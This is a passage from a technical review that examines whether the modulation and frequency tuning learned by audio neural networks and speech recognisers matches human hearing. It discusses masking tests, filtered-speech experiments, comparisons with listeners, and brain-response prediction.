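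The same removal did not lower word scores, so a filter tuned to 5 cycles per kilohertz is outside the range most important for understanding sentences but inside the range that matters for identifying a speaker's gender. A researcher who compared the speaker filters with the intelligibility results would use the wrong listening task as the reference.

It is less certain that the speaker filters follow voice pitch. Around 500 Hz, the bands of the layer's spectrogram are about 46 Hz apart, so the harmonics of a 200 Hz voice repeat every 4.3 bands, or 0.23 cycles per band. If the low region's limit of 0.08 is also in cycles per band, these harmonics fall well outside it. But two formants 500 Hz apart give 0.09, which is just outside it too. The share of filters in the low region therefore can't show whether the filters follow pitch or formants, but a list of their spectral modulations could.

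The layer also verified speakers worse than SincNet, with an error of 6.4% against 3.9%. Riad and colleagues suggest that modulations alone are not enough to tell speakers apart, and that harmonic structure may be harder to learn from their layer's output than from the spectrogram. Another possible reason is that SincNet receives the raw waveform, while their layer receives a mel spectrogram, which blurs the harmonics at high frequencies. In either case, the speaker filters show the best use training could make of this layer, and the task may need something different.

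The bird result is even harder to interpret. A single linear layer using the filters' output was right 43% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A random forest, which can use combinations of features, reached 69% from the full set of modulations in each call. The concentration of filters at low modulations may therefore reflect what a linear classifier can use more than what distinguishes the calls.

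Models that learn filters for audio frequency show the same dependence on the task. Each SincNet filter is a band-pass filter whose only trained parameters are its lower and upper cutoff frequencies. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, trained SincNet to identify speakers and summed the responses of all its filters. The sum had peaks in three places: in the range of voice pitch; near 500 Hz, where first formants lie on average; and between 900 and 1,400 Hz, where some second formants lie. The summed response of an ordinary network without the band-pass restriction had no clear formant peaks.

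Learned filters depend on the training sounds as well as the task. Ravanelli and Bengio added strong noise between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz to a set of recordings and trained both networks to recognise the speech. Both learned to avoid that band. Someone who didn't know about the noise might take the gap for a strange departure from the ear's even coverage of frequencies. By contrast, *On feature representations for marmoset vocal communication analysis* (2025) reports that learned filters also emphasised the region around 10,000 Hz and above when the recordings contained high enough frequencies. Most speech models don't cover that region, but most marmoset calls lie above 8,000 Hz.

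### Solutions unlike the ear's

The 2019 networks matched the auditory system in modulation tuning but not in tuning to audio frequency. Koumura and colleagues measured frequency tuning by playing pure tones at many frequencies and levels, averaging each unit's activity over time, and finding the faintest tone at each frequency that produced a response. For an auditory neuron, the curve of these thresholds usually has one sharp trough, at the frequency where the neuron is most sensitive. Units in the first three layers had many troughs, and those around layer 5 had a few large troughs and many small ones. In higher layers the curves were more complex, with no clear band-pass shape.

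The layout probably explains part of this. Each first-layer unit combines three samples spaced 174 samples apart in a recording sampled 44,100 times per second. Two tones that differ by 44,100/174, or 253 Hz, give the unit the same pattern of inputs. Its threshold curve must therefore repeat every 253 Hz, about 87 times over the full range of the recording, regardless of training. Layers 4 and 5 combine samples only 6 and 4 apart, which may be why a few large troughs stand out there.

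Neurons get their sharp frequency tuning from the mechanics of the inner ear, and the network had no equivalent. Koumura and colleagues conclude that auditory-like modulation tuning can arise without it. A match in modulation tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model analyses sound frequency as the ear does.

According to *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, the model's first-layer filters also have wide passbands with centres spaced roughly evenly in Hz, whereas the ear's filters are closer together at low frequencies. About 14% of the model's filters respond most at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency in the recording. The passbands have to be wide because a filter 0.6 milliseconds long cannot separate nearby frequencies.

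Choi and Yeo (2022), in *Opening the Black box of wav2vec Feature Encoder*, reached a similar conclusion about spacing from the output of the whole convolutional encoder. They fed it pure tones in steps of 10 Hz and measured how much the output changed at each step. The changes were about equally large at all frequencies, unlike on the mel and Bark scales. A similar test in the *Comparative Analysis* paper found less even spacing, so the evidence for even spacing is clearer for the first layer than for the whole encoder.

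A set of learned filters can resemble auditory filters in some respects but not others. *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* (2017) reports that training made some filters asymmetric in time, with a sharp start and a slow decay, like auditory filters. Training also changed some filters so that their output no longer gives a clean envelope. A description of filters as "auditory-like" should therefore specify which property matches.

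A model may also benefit from filters that the inner ear lacks. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner (2022), in *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition*, started SincNet from a mel filterbank. Some filters stayed narrow, but others widened to cover large parts of the spectrum. With 30 fixed narrow filters, the network's error rate on speech sounds was 18.0%. Adding 16 fixed wide filters reduced it to 17.7%, and training the filters reduced it to 17.5%.

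They suggest that wide filters help separate voiced sounds from noise, because the harmonics of a voice can line up when they add, while the components of noise add randomly. If a filter passes nine components of equal size, the sum of the harmonics can reach nine times the size of one component, but the sum for noise is typically only about three times.

In principle, later layers could build wide filters from narrow ones. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner blamed the layers' failure to do so partly on max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each short stretch. When they removed the pooling after the first layer and downsampled later, the error fell from 17.5% to 16.8%, although some wide filters still appeared. They know of no structure in the inner ear that acts as a wide filter, but think the midbrain might do something equivalent. The wide filters could be a useful solution,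 a side effect of pooling, or a match to a later stage of hearing.

The 0.3-point gain from adding wide filters is weak evidence. Ravanelli and Bengio found that, on the same set of recordings, the error varied across random starts with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.2 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, about as large as the gain. The 0.7-point improvement from changing the pooling is more convincing.

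The *Comparative Analysis* paper reports the opposite result for a different front end, with 150 unconstrained filters. Setting the weights of the 20 filters with the flattest frequency responses to zero changed the word error by less than 0.1 points, while doing the same to five of the most sharply tuned filters clearly increased it. The flat filters seem to result from imperfect training, and fewer of them appeared when Vieting and colleagues later trained a similar front end with a different procedure. An odd shape alone therefore doesn't show whether a filter is useful.

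### Taking one filter through the checks

The 200 Hz unit from the start of this section illustrates the whole procedure. Suppose it is in the second of eight layers, its layer produces 1,000 outputs per second, and each output covers 20 milliseconds of sound. The results below are invented. The checks that take the least work come first.

1. **Check that the model can represent the value.** The layer can follow modulations up to 500 Hz, and 20 milliseconds hold a full cycle at 50 Hz or above, so a peak at 200 Hz is possible. For a filter read from stored weights, this step includes checking the units.
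2. **Look for an artefact.** The unit combines inputs 1 millisecond apart, so its response pattern repeats only every 1,000 Hz. If the inputs were 5 milliseconds apart, the peak at 200 Hz could simply be a copy of its response to steady sound. A steady 3,200 Hz tone would alias to 200 Hz, but the unit does not respond to it. The other units in the layer peak at many different rates.
3. **Compare it with the right stage.** The researcher had decided beforehand to compare the second layer with the cochlear nucleus, and 200 Hz is within the range there.
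4. **Mask the unit.** The verification error rises from 4.0% to 4.6%. Masking each of 50 other units in the layer changes the error by 0.05 points on average and never by more than 0.2, so the model depends on this unit more than most.
5. **Find what it follows in the training sounds.** A filter that passes two neighbouring harmonics of a 200 Hz voice gives an output whose envelope fluctuates at 200 Hz. The unit responds in step with the voices of most women but few men. When the researcher raises the pitch of a man's recording from 130 to 200 Hz, the unit starts to follow it.
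6. **Change the task.** The same network trained to recognise phonemes has no units that peak above 100 Hz.

The unit is therefore tuned to the pitch of higher voices, which helps verify speakers. Neurons in the brainstem can also follow this rate, so the unit seemed non-auditory only because it was first compared with cortex.

If masking had changed nothing and the phoneme network had contained the same peak, the unit would probably be an artifact of training or of the layout. If masking had raised the error but no feature of the sounds and no stage of hearing had fitted the tuning, the unit might be a solution unlike the ear's. That conclusion would be provisional, because physiologists have tested only some stages, species and sounds.

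The last two checks require the most computation, and retraining a large model may be impossible. Comparing existing models trained for different tasks is an alternative, but it gives weaker evidence because they usually also differ in architecture and training data.

### Filters that match but do not help

The opposite error is to accept a filter because its tuning is within the biological range, even though the model does not need it. Schädler, Meyer and Kollmeier (2012), in *Spectro-temporal modulation subspace-spanning filter bank features for robust automatic speech recognition*, used the outputs of 41 fixed Gabor filters to recognise spoken digits in noise. To test which modulations the recogniser needed, they removed the outputs for one modulation at a time, then retrained and retested the recogniser.

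Removing the filters at 25 Hz and 0.25 cycles per channel raised recognition accuracy by about 2 percentage points when the training recordings were free of noise. A rate of 25 Hz is well within the range of best rates in monkey auditory cortex, and the spectral value is about 1.3 cycles per octave near 1,000 Hz. Removing the coarsest purely spectral filter, at 0.03 cycles per channel, also improved recognition. Near 1,000 Hz, that is about 0.23 cycles per kilohertz, which falls in the band whose removal most impaired sentence comprehension for Elliott and Theunissen's listeners. Schädler and colleagues explain that the 0.03 filter averages over about 300 milliseconds, so it mainly captures the tonal colour of the recording channel, which changes between recordings.

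Filters tuned to 4 Hz, the most common temporal modulation in speech, were not especially important either. The recogniser could still have used slow modulation, because the purely spectral filters also pass slow changes and the recogniser itself tracks changes at that speed. A rate can therefore be important in speech even when a particular filter tuned to it is not.

Removing a filter and retraining the model shows whether other filters can replace it, while masking the filter without retraining shows whether the trained model uses it. If two filters carry the same information, each could look unimportant in the first test, but masking one could still cause errors in the second.

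Counting filters without checking whether the model uses them can make a claim about the whole model misleading. Suppose 70 of a layer's 100 filters lie in the biological range, but masking shows that only 30 filters affect the error, and 12 of those are in range. Then 70% of all the filters are in range, but only 40% of those that affect the error are.

### The case for auditory constraints, and the cost

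Restricting filters to auditory-like shapes can improve a model. The Gabor layer detected speech better than free filters of the same size. SincNet, averaged over five runs, got 17.2% of speech sounds wrong on clean recordings, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary network. On recordings with noise and echoes, its word error rate was 37.2%, compared with 40.1%. Ravanelli and Bengio note that the ordinary network's filters often had noisy or multi-band responses, especially when there was little training data. A layer of 80 filters with 100 weights each has 8,000 numbers to learn, while SincNet has 160. SincNet also learned to avoid the noisy band sooner.

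Schädler and colleagues make a similar case for modulation filters. Their Gabor filters reduced word errors by 28% relative to a standard compressed spectrum when the training recordings were clean, and by 16% when some contained noise. But these filters ignore constant energy, which cancels the effect of the recording channel, and the standard input had no such correction. Some of the gain may come from this correction and have little to do with hearing.

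Fixed auditory features can still beat learned ones. In the 2025 experiments of Vieting and colleagues, the mel spectrogram had a word error rate of 5.6% on the harder test recordings, compared with 5.9% to 6.3% for the learned front ends. The team had tuned the training procedure less for the learned front ends, so the gap may shrink with more tuning.

These results support restricting the shape of filters, but not forcing their tuning into a biological range. SincNet's band edges and the Gabor layer's modulations could change during training. Schädler and colleagues limited the range, but they took its starting values from existing speech features and adjusted it according to recognition accuracy, rather than basing it on neurons.

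The best range also depended on the training recordings. Lowering the fastest modulation from 25 to about 18 Hz raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.3% with clean training, but reduced it from 88.1% to 87.5% when the training included noise. A fixed limit of about 20 Hz, based on auditory cortex, would probably have improved accuracy with clean training and slightly reduced it when the training included noise.

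Forcing the tuning into the biological range could hurt performance much more on other tasks. A layer confined to the modulations that matter most for understanding words would lose the ones that distinguish many women's voices from men's. The constraint would also remove the evidence needed to compare the filters with hearing, because filters that cannot leave the range will match it whatever they learn.

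One way to measure how restricting filters to the biological range affects errors is to train two versions of the model, one with the restriction and one without, using several random starts for each. If the unrestricted version learns filters outside the range and makes fewer errors, those filters are probably useful. If both versions make the same number of errors on the task, the restricted one has the advantage of being easier to interpret.

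## Testing whether matched filters do what their tuning suggests

A tuning curve shows which sounds make a unit respond, but not whether or how the rest of the model uses that response. Researchers can test this by disabling units, or by removing modulations from the sound and comparing the model's errors with listeners' errors. These tests can give different results for the same model.

### Disabling units by their tuning

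Researchers usually disable a unit by replacing its output with a constant, ideally its average output on ordinary speech. If a unit's output always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, setting it to zero gives the next layer a value it never received in training. The resulting errors may have little to do with losing the modulation the unit carried.

Disabling one unit often changes little because others carry the same information, so it makes sense to disable groups. An experimenter could sort a layer's units by best modulation rate, disable 20 from one band at a time and count the extra word errors. Disabling 20 random units gives a baseline. The intact recogniser then transcribes speech with the same band of modulation rates removed. The invented results below show extra word error in percentage points, and disabling the random units added 2 points.

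| | 1–3 Hz | 3–7 Hz | 7–15 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable 20 units tuned to the band | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Remove the band from the input | 12 | 20 | 5 |

This recogniser depends most on modulations of 3 to 7 Hz, as listeners do, but hardly at all on the units tuned to them. The slow modulations must therefore reach later layers by another route. Low-pass units could carry them, and these belong to none of the groups because they have no best rate. Units with best rates of 7 to 15 Hz could also carry them, because most tuning curves are broad. A histogram of best rates would not show how little the recogniser depends on the units tuned to 3 to 7 Hz, or how else the slow modulations reach later layers.

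Schädler and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test by leaving out parts of a Gabor filter bank's output. *Thoughts on the potential to compensate a hearing loss in noise* describes a test of this kind in which the filter bank's finest spectral modulations, around a quarter of a cycle per band, seemed important for recognising speech in noise, while still finer ones did not help. Near 1,000 Hz, that limit is about 1.3 cycles per octave, within the 2 cycles per octave that matter to listeners.

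### Letting a recogniser weight its modulations

Training can also set the strength of each modulation. Sadhu and Hermansky (2022), in *Importance of Different Temporal Modulations of Speech*, split the envelope of each frequency band into 80 modulation rates, spaced 0.67 Hz apart, and multiplied each by an adjustable weight that started at 1. The recogniser trained on 15 hours of read speech with simulated room echo and background noise. Adjusting the weights and the recogniser together from the start gave poor results, so the weights stayed fixed for the first 60 of 150 passes through the data.

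The average weight was highest at 3 to 6 Hz. Sadhu and Hermansky also measured how much information the strength of each modulation carries about the phoneme being spoken, and this peaked in the same range. The peak was at 4 to 5 Hz in low-frequency bands and 6 to 7 Hz in high-frequency bands. Silipo and colleagues' listeners also relied on faster modulations at high audio frequencies, although their shift was much larger.

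A high weight on a modulation does not prove that the recogniser depends on it, because later layers can amplify or weaken that modulation. A better test is whether the weights help a different recogniser. Sadhu and Hermansky put the weights unchanged into a smaller recogniser and trained it on limited amounts of speech.

| Hours of training speech | Word error, all weights 1 | Word error, reused weights |
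|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.6% | 34.7% |
| 9 | 50.7% | 29.3% |
| 15 | 29.5% | 29.0% |

The reused weights helped a lot with 7 or 9 hours of speech and hardly at all with 15. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the ordinary recogniser did worse with 9 hours than with 7, which suggests that training was unstable. The weights also came from similar material, since the echoing recordings were altered versions of the same newspaper-reading corpus. The experiment shows that emphasising slow modulations helps when data are scarce, but it did not compare the learned weights with a hand-drawn textbook curve that peaks at 4 Hz.

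### Playing filtered speech to a recogniser

Elliott and Theunissen's method can be used to filter speech for recognisers as well as human listeners. In *Investigating the Impact of Spectral and Temporal Degradation*, Ashihara, Moriya and Kashino (2021) applied it to recognisers they had trained on 211 hours of English talks or 516 hours of Japanese speech. They removed temporal modulations above 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 Hz. In separate tests, they removed spectral modulations above 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cycles per kilohertz.

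Errors rose as the temporal cutoff fell, and Ashihara and colleagues describe the curve as a good match to the human one. The recogniser's layout may have contributed to this, because its two convolutional layers reduce 100 frames per second to 25, so units in later layers can follow modulations in step only up to 12.5 Hz. The human scores came from earlier studies that used different sentences, and Elliott and Theunissen's listeners heard theirs in noise, so the shapes of the two curves can be compared but their heights cannot.

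A second manipulation in the same study makes a sharper prediction. The experimenter cuts a recording into short segments, plays each one backwards and keeps the segments in order. If the segments last $w$ seconds, the part of an envelope fluctuation at rate $f$ that keeps its original timing is

$$\frac{\sin 2\pi f w}{2\pi f w}$$

When speech is reversed in 25-millisecond segments, a 4 Hz fluctuation keeps 94% of its size. It keeps 76% with 50-millisecond segments and 23% with 100-millisecond ones, while an 8 Hz fluctuation keeps only 23% at 50 milliseconds. A listener who relies on modulations near 4 Hz should therefore cope at 50 milliseconds and fail at around 100, while one who relies on 8 Hz should fail at around 50. People follow the 4 Hz pattern, and so did the recognisers. The test doesn't isolate the effect of modulation tuning, because reversal also scrambles brief cues such as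 the burst of a "t".

The recognisers did worse on noise-vocoded speech, which keeps the envelope in a few frequency bands and replaces everything else with noise. Listeners understand it almost perfectly with four bands, but the recognisers' performance had not fully recovered with five. They did better when the filtering only blurred the spectrogram along the frequency axis, so lost spectral detail is probably only part of the problem. The noise also adds random fluctuations to each band, which affected the recognisers but which listeners seem to ignore.

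The recognisers also failed to match people on interrupted speech. When regular bursts of loud noise replace half of a recording, listeners fill in the gaps, especially when the interruptions are faster. None of the models did this as well. Training on noisy recordings helped somewhat, so part of the difference comes from the training data.

Anyone repeating these tests should score people and models the same way. Elliott and Theunissen counted the words listeners got right, whereas word error rate also counts extra words as errors. If a listener types seven words of a ten-word sentence correctly and leaves the rest blank, the score is 70% correct and the error rate is 30%. A recogniser that gets the same seven words right, gets the other three wrong and adds four extra words is also 70% correct, but its error rate is 70%. Some of the error rates in Ashihara and colleagues' experiment exceeded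 100% because of extra words.

### Where recognisers and listeners part

Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran a much wider set of listening tests. According to PyPI's *HumanlikeHearing*, the page for their testing software, the recognisers were Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a hybrid system built with the Kaldi toolkit, and the large version of wav2vec 2.0. The manipulations included:

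- filtering out spectral or temporal modulations
- clipping the waveform, which cuts off either its peaks or its quietest parts
- changing the periodicity of the voice, meaning the regular pulsing that gives it a pitch
- adding competing talkers, or noise that was itself modulated or periodic

Some systems agreed with people on some tests, but all three diverged markedly on others. They used temporal fine structure and periodicity differently from people, and they also differed in spectral invariance, which is how well recognition copes with changes in the available frequencies. The form of the input can't fully explain the fine-structure result, because wav2vec 2.0 receives the raw waveform, which contains all the fine structure.

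Weerts and colleagues concluded that none of the systems was yet a strong proxy for human speech recognition, although newer and more accurate ones tended to match people better. *Features of hearing* (Weerts, 2021) adds that some may still be useful for narrower questions. One could be which modulations carry the words, since a model can be used to answer this even if it doesn't use pitch as people do.

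The number of test sentences limits how small a difference such tests can detect. The software's documentation recommends at least 20 sentences per condition and preferably about 100. With eight-word sentences and an error rate of 30%, the standard error is at least 3.6 percentage points for 20 sentences and at least 1.6 for 100. If a recogniser seems to lose 3 points more than listeners do in a 20-sentence test, the two may not actually differ.

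Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, compared patterns of model and human performance across eight manipulations of speech. Models resembled people when the experimenters reversed or shuffled short segments, stretched or compressed the speech, reduced the spectrogram to coarse tiles, or replaced either the envelope or the fine structure with that of noise. Models differed from people and from one another when noise or silence interrupted the speech, which agrees with the restoration failure that Ashihara and colleagues found. A self-supervised transformer with waveform input came closest to the human pattern.

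All the models failed on repackaged speech, which is made by compressing a recording in time, cutting it up and inserting silence between the pieces. For example, 250 milliseconds of speech compressed by a factor of three lasts 83 milliseconds, and 167 milliseconds of silence restores the original timing. People find the compressed speech hard to follow. They understand it far better once the silences restore the timing, and worse again when the silences are longer still. The models' errors only increased as the silences grew.

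Modulation tuning would not predict this failure. Compression by three moves a 5 Hz envelope to 15 Hz, and the silences then add a rhythm of four packets per second. A unit tuned to 4 Hz would respond strongly to that rhythm even if the model could no longer recognise the words. Adolfi and colleagues list several explanations for human recovery. Brain rhythms may need time to process each packet, the silences may restore the landmarks in the envelope, or the auditory system may analyse sound over short and long windows at once. The damped oscillators described in the first section keep responding after a sound stops, but ordinary filters do not. Responses during silence may therefore distinguish the two mechanisms even when their tuning curves are the same.

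Adolfi and colleagues think that neither a different training regimen nor a larger model would fix the failure, and that the models may need substantial changes to their architecture. They did not test this by training models on repackaged speech. They are also cautious about the models' successes, because if the information in speech lies mostly in certain modulations, any system that recognises speech will lose accuracy when those modulations are removed, however it works inside.

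### Current recognisers

More recently, Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British English listeners against wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper. The University of Zurich reports that one system, trained on more than 500 years' worth of speech, outperformed the listeners. In difficult conditions, people wrote down grammatical fragments and left out what they had not heard. Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to write complete sentences, filling the gaps with wrong information.

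Whisper can predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so removing a band of modulations may raise its word errors only slightly, even if its early filters have lost a great deal of information. This makes it harder to infer what the filters do from word errors. Testing with nonsense syllables or sentences with unpredictable words would reduce the help from context for both the model and people.

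*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that Whisper also differs from listeners in how its errors change with speech rate. Speeding up a recording by half turns a 4 Hz envelope into a 6 Hz one, so this difference is directly relevant to how a model uses temporal modulation. The study suggests that Whisper's attention layers may combine information over time differently from people, or that its training data may have contained too few large changes of rate for it to learn the human pattern. Retraining on speech with varied rates could help distinguish between these explanations. Until then, the study advises caution about using a recogniser to judge how intelligible synthetic speech is to people.

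A difference in errors does not show which part of the model caused it. Saddler and McDermott (2024) propose training models on different simulated neural codes and comparing their behaviour to learn which features of the code human behaviour requires. They applied this to precise spike timing. To test modulation the same way, an experimenter could train one recogniser on envelopes that keep only fluctuations below 8 Hz and another on full envelopes. If only the second made errors like a listener's, the faster modulations would be necessary for the resemblance.

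### Tuning match and recognition accuracy

If auditory tuning helps recognition, networks with a closer match should recognise sounds better. In 2019, Koumura and colleagues compared 39 layouts and found rank correlations between similarity to auditory tuning and accuracy of 0.51 for environmental sounds and 0.33 for speech. These correlations account for only about 26% and 11% of the variation in rank, so most of the differences in accuracy had other causes. Filter sizes also differed between the layouts, and a layout that suits the task might raise both accuracy and similarity without either affecting the other.

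In the 2023 listening tests by Koumura and colleagues, more accurate networks had more human-like detection thresholds among the everyday-sound networks, but the correlation was not significant among the speech networks. Accuracy ranged from 4.3% to 49.2% for the everyday-sound networks, but only from 49.9% to 77.1% for the speech networks. A narrower range weakens a correlation, without removing it, even when the underlying relationship is the same. For example, a correlation of 0.70 falls to about 0.51 if the spread of accuracies shrinks to 60% of its original size, roughly the ratio of the two ranges here.

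Koumura and colleagues suggest that the relationship levels off, so that networks that fail at recognition have thresholds unlike people's, while those that succeed have fairly human-like thresholds however well they do. The thresholds of the speech networks varied little between layouts, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a human-like threshold curve shows that a network has learned its task but is little help in judging which of two competent recognisers is better.

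The negative result for speech is also weak evidence against a correlation. With 20 networks and a correction for testing 13 layers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.33, the value for speech in 2019, would usually go undetected.

A narrow range of accuracy does not always hide a link. The 2019 networks for environmental sounds ranged only from 28.2% to 45.1% in accuracy but still gave a correlation of 0.51. Neural tuning may keep changing after detection thresholds have settled, or the larger number of networks may explain the difference. Measuring both kinds of similarity on the same networks would help decide between these explanations.

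### Predicting brain activity

The other common test of an auditory model is to predict recorded brain activity from weighted combinations of its units' responses. Tuckute and colleagues did this for fMRI, and *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li and colleagues, 2023) did it for activity from the auditory nerve to the cortex. The analyst fits the weights on some sounds and scores the predictions on others.

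A mixture can have tuning that none of its units has. Suppose two units have these average activities for noise at four modulation rates:

| Modulation rate (Hz) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A minus B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both units are low-pass, so neither has a best rate. The difference between them peaks at 4 Hz and could predict the responses of a brain site tuned to 4 Hz very well, but a comparison of best rates would show no match between this layer and the brain.

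A unit can also match a neuron's modulation tuning and still predict its response badly. Both may prefer 4 Hz, with identical tuning curves, while the unit follows the envelope around 500 Hz and the neuron follows the one around 5,000 Hz. Those envelopes are usually very different in speech. Matched modulation tuning leads to good prediction only if audio frequency, response delay and any nonlinear behaviour match as well.

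Natural sounds make prediction even easier, because many properties of speech rise and fall together. A model feature that marks the start of each syllable will predict a site that follows the 4 Hz envelope, since syllables produce that envelope. A prediction score can also be a poor guide to how tuning is arranged. Al-Tahan and colleagues' networks predicted brain scans about equally well whether their maps of preferred rates were smooth or disordered.

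Interpretable features can show how much of a layer's success in predicting recordings comes from modulation. The analyst fits the recordings three times, first with a bank of modulation filters, then with the model's layer, then with both. Suppose these explain 30%, 36% and 40% of the variation in a site's response. The layer explains 10 percentage points that the filters miss, the filters explain 4 that the layer misses, and either can explain the other 26. Most of the layer's success could then come from modulation. If the filters explained only 5% and the layer 35%, most of the layer's success would have to come from something else.

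The analyst can also leave the units with matched tuning out of the fit to brain responses. If the prediction score barely falls, other units can supply the same prediction. Whisper's early layers are the natural place to try this, because they seem to carry mainly the envelope and fine spectral detail. Disabling the same units inside the recogniser would show whether the ones that matter for predicting the brain also matter for recognising words. Adolfi and colleagues point out that recognisers that predict brain scans fairly well still respond differently from people in several of the team's listening tests.

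### Classifying sounds from modulations alone

Auditory-style features may be useful in practice. On Chang and colleagues' six classes of speech, music and environmental sound, a small classifier with modulation features and no pretraining came within 0.04 to 0.07 of large pretrained networks.

The same type of classifier scored only 0.48 with an ordinary spectrogram, against 0.81 with the modulation features, although those features are computed from a spectrogram and cannot contain information that it lacks. The transformation mainly makes the information easier to use. A modulation power spectrum stays almost the same when a sound starts a little later, whereas the spectrogram changes at every point, so the small classifier has to learn from examples that the shifted and unshifted versions are the same sound.

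The result shows that modulations are enough to separate these broad classes. It does not extend to recognising words, because the modulation power spectrum discards the order of events. A recording of "cat" played backwards has the same modulation power spectrum, except that its sweeps change direction. The result also does not show that the pretrained networks rely on modulations, because they could reach a similar score by detecting voices, instruments and engines from other cues.

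A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could reveal whether the modulation features are present in a pretrained network, but not whether the network uses them. Filtering the test clips would be more informative. If removing modulations of 3 to 7 Hz made both the small classifier and the pretrained network classify speech as music, the network would probably depend on the same information as the classifier. If only the small classifier failed, the network would have another way to recognise speech, even if many of its filters were tuned to 4 Hz.
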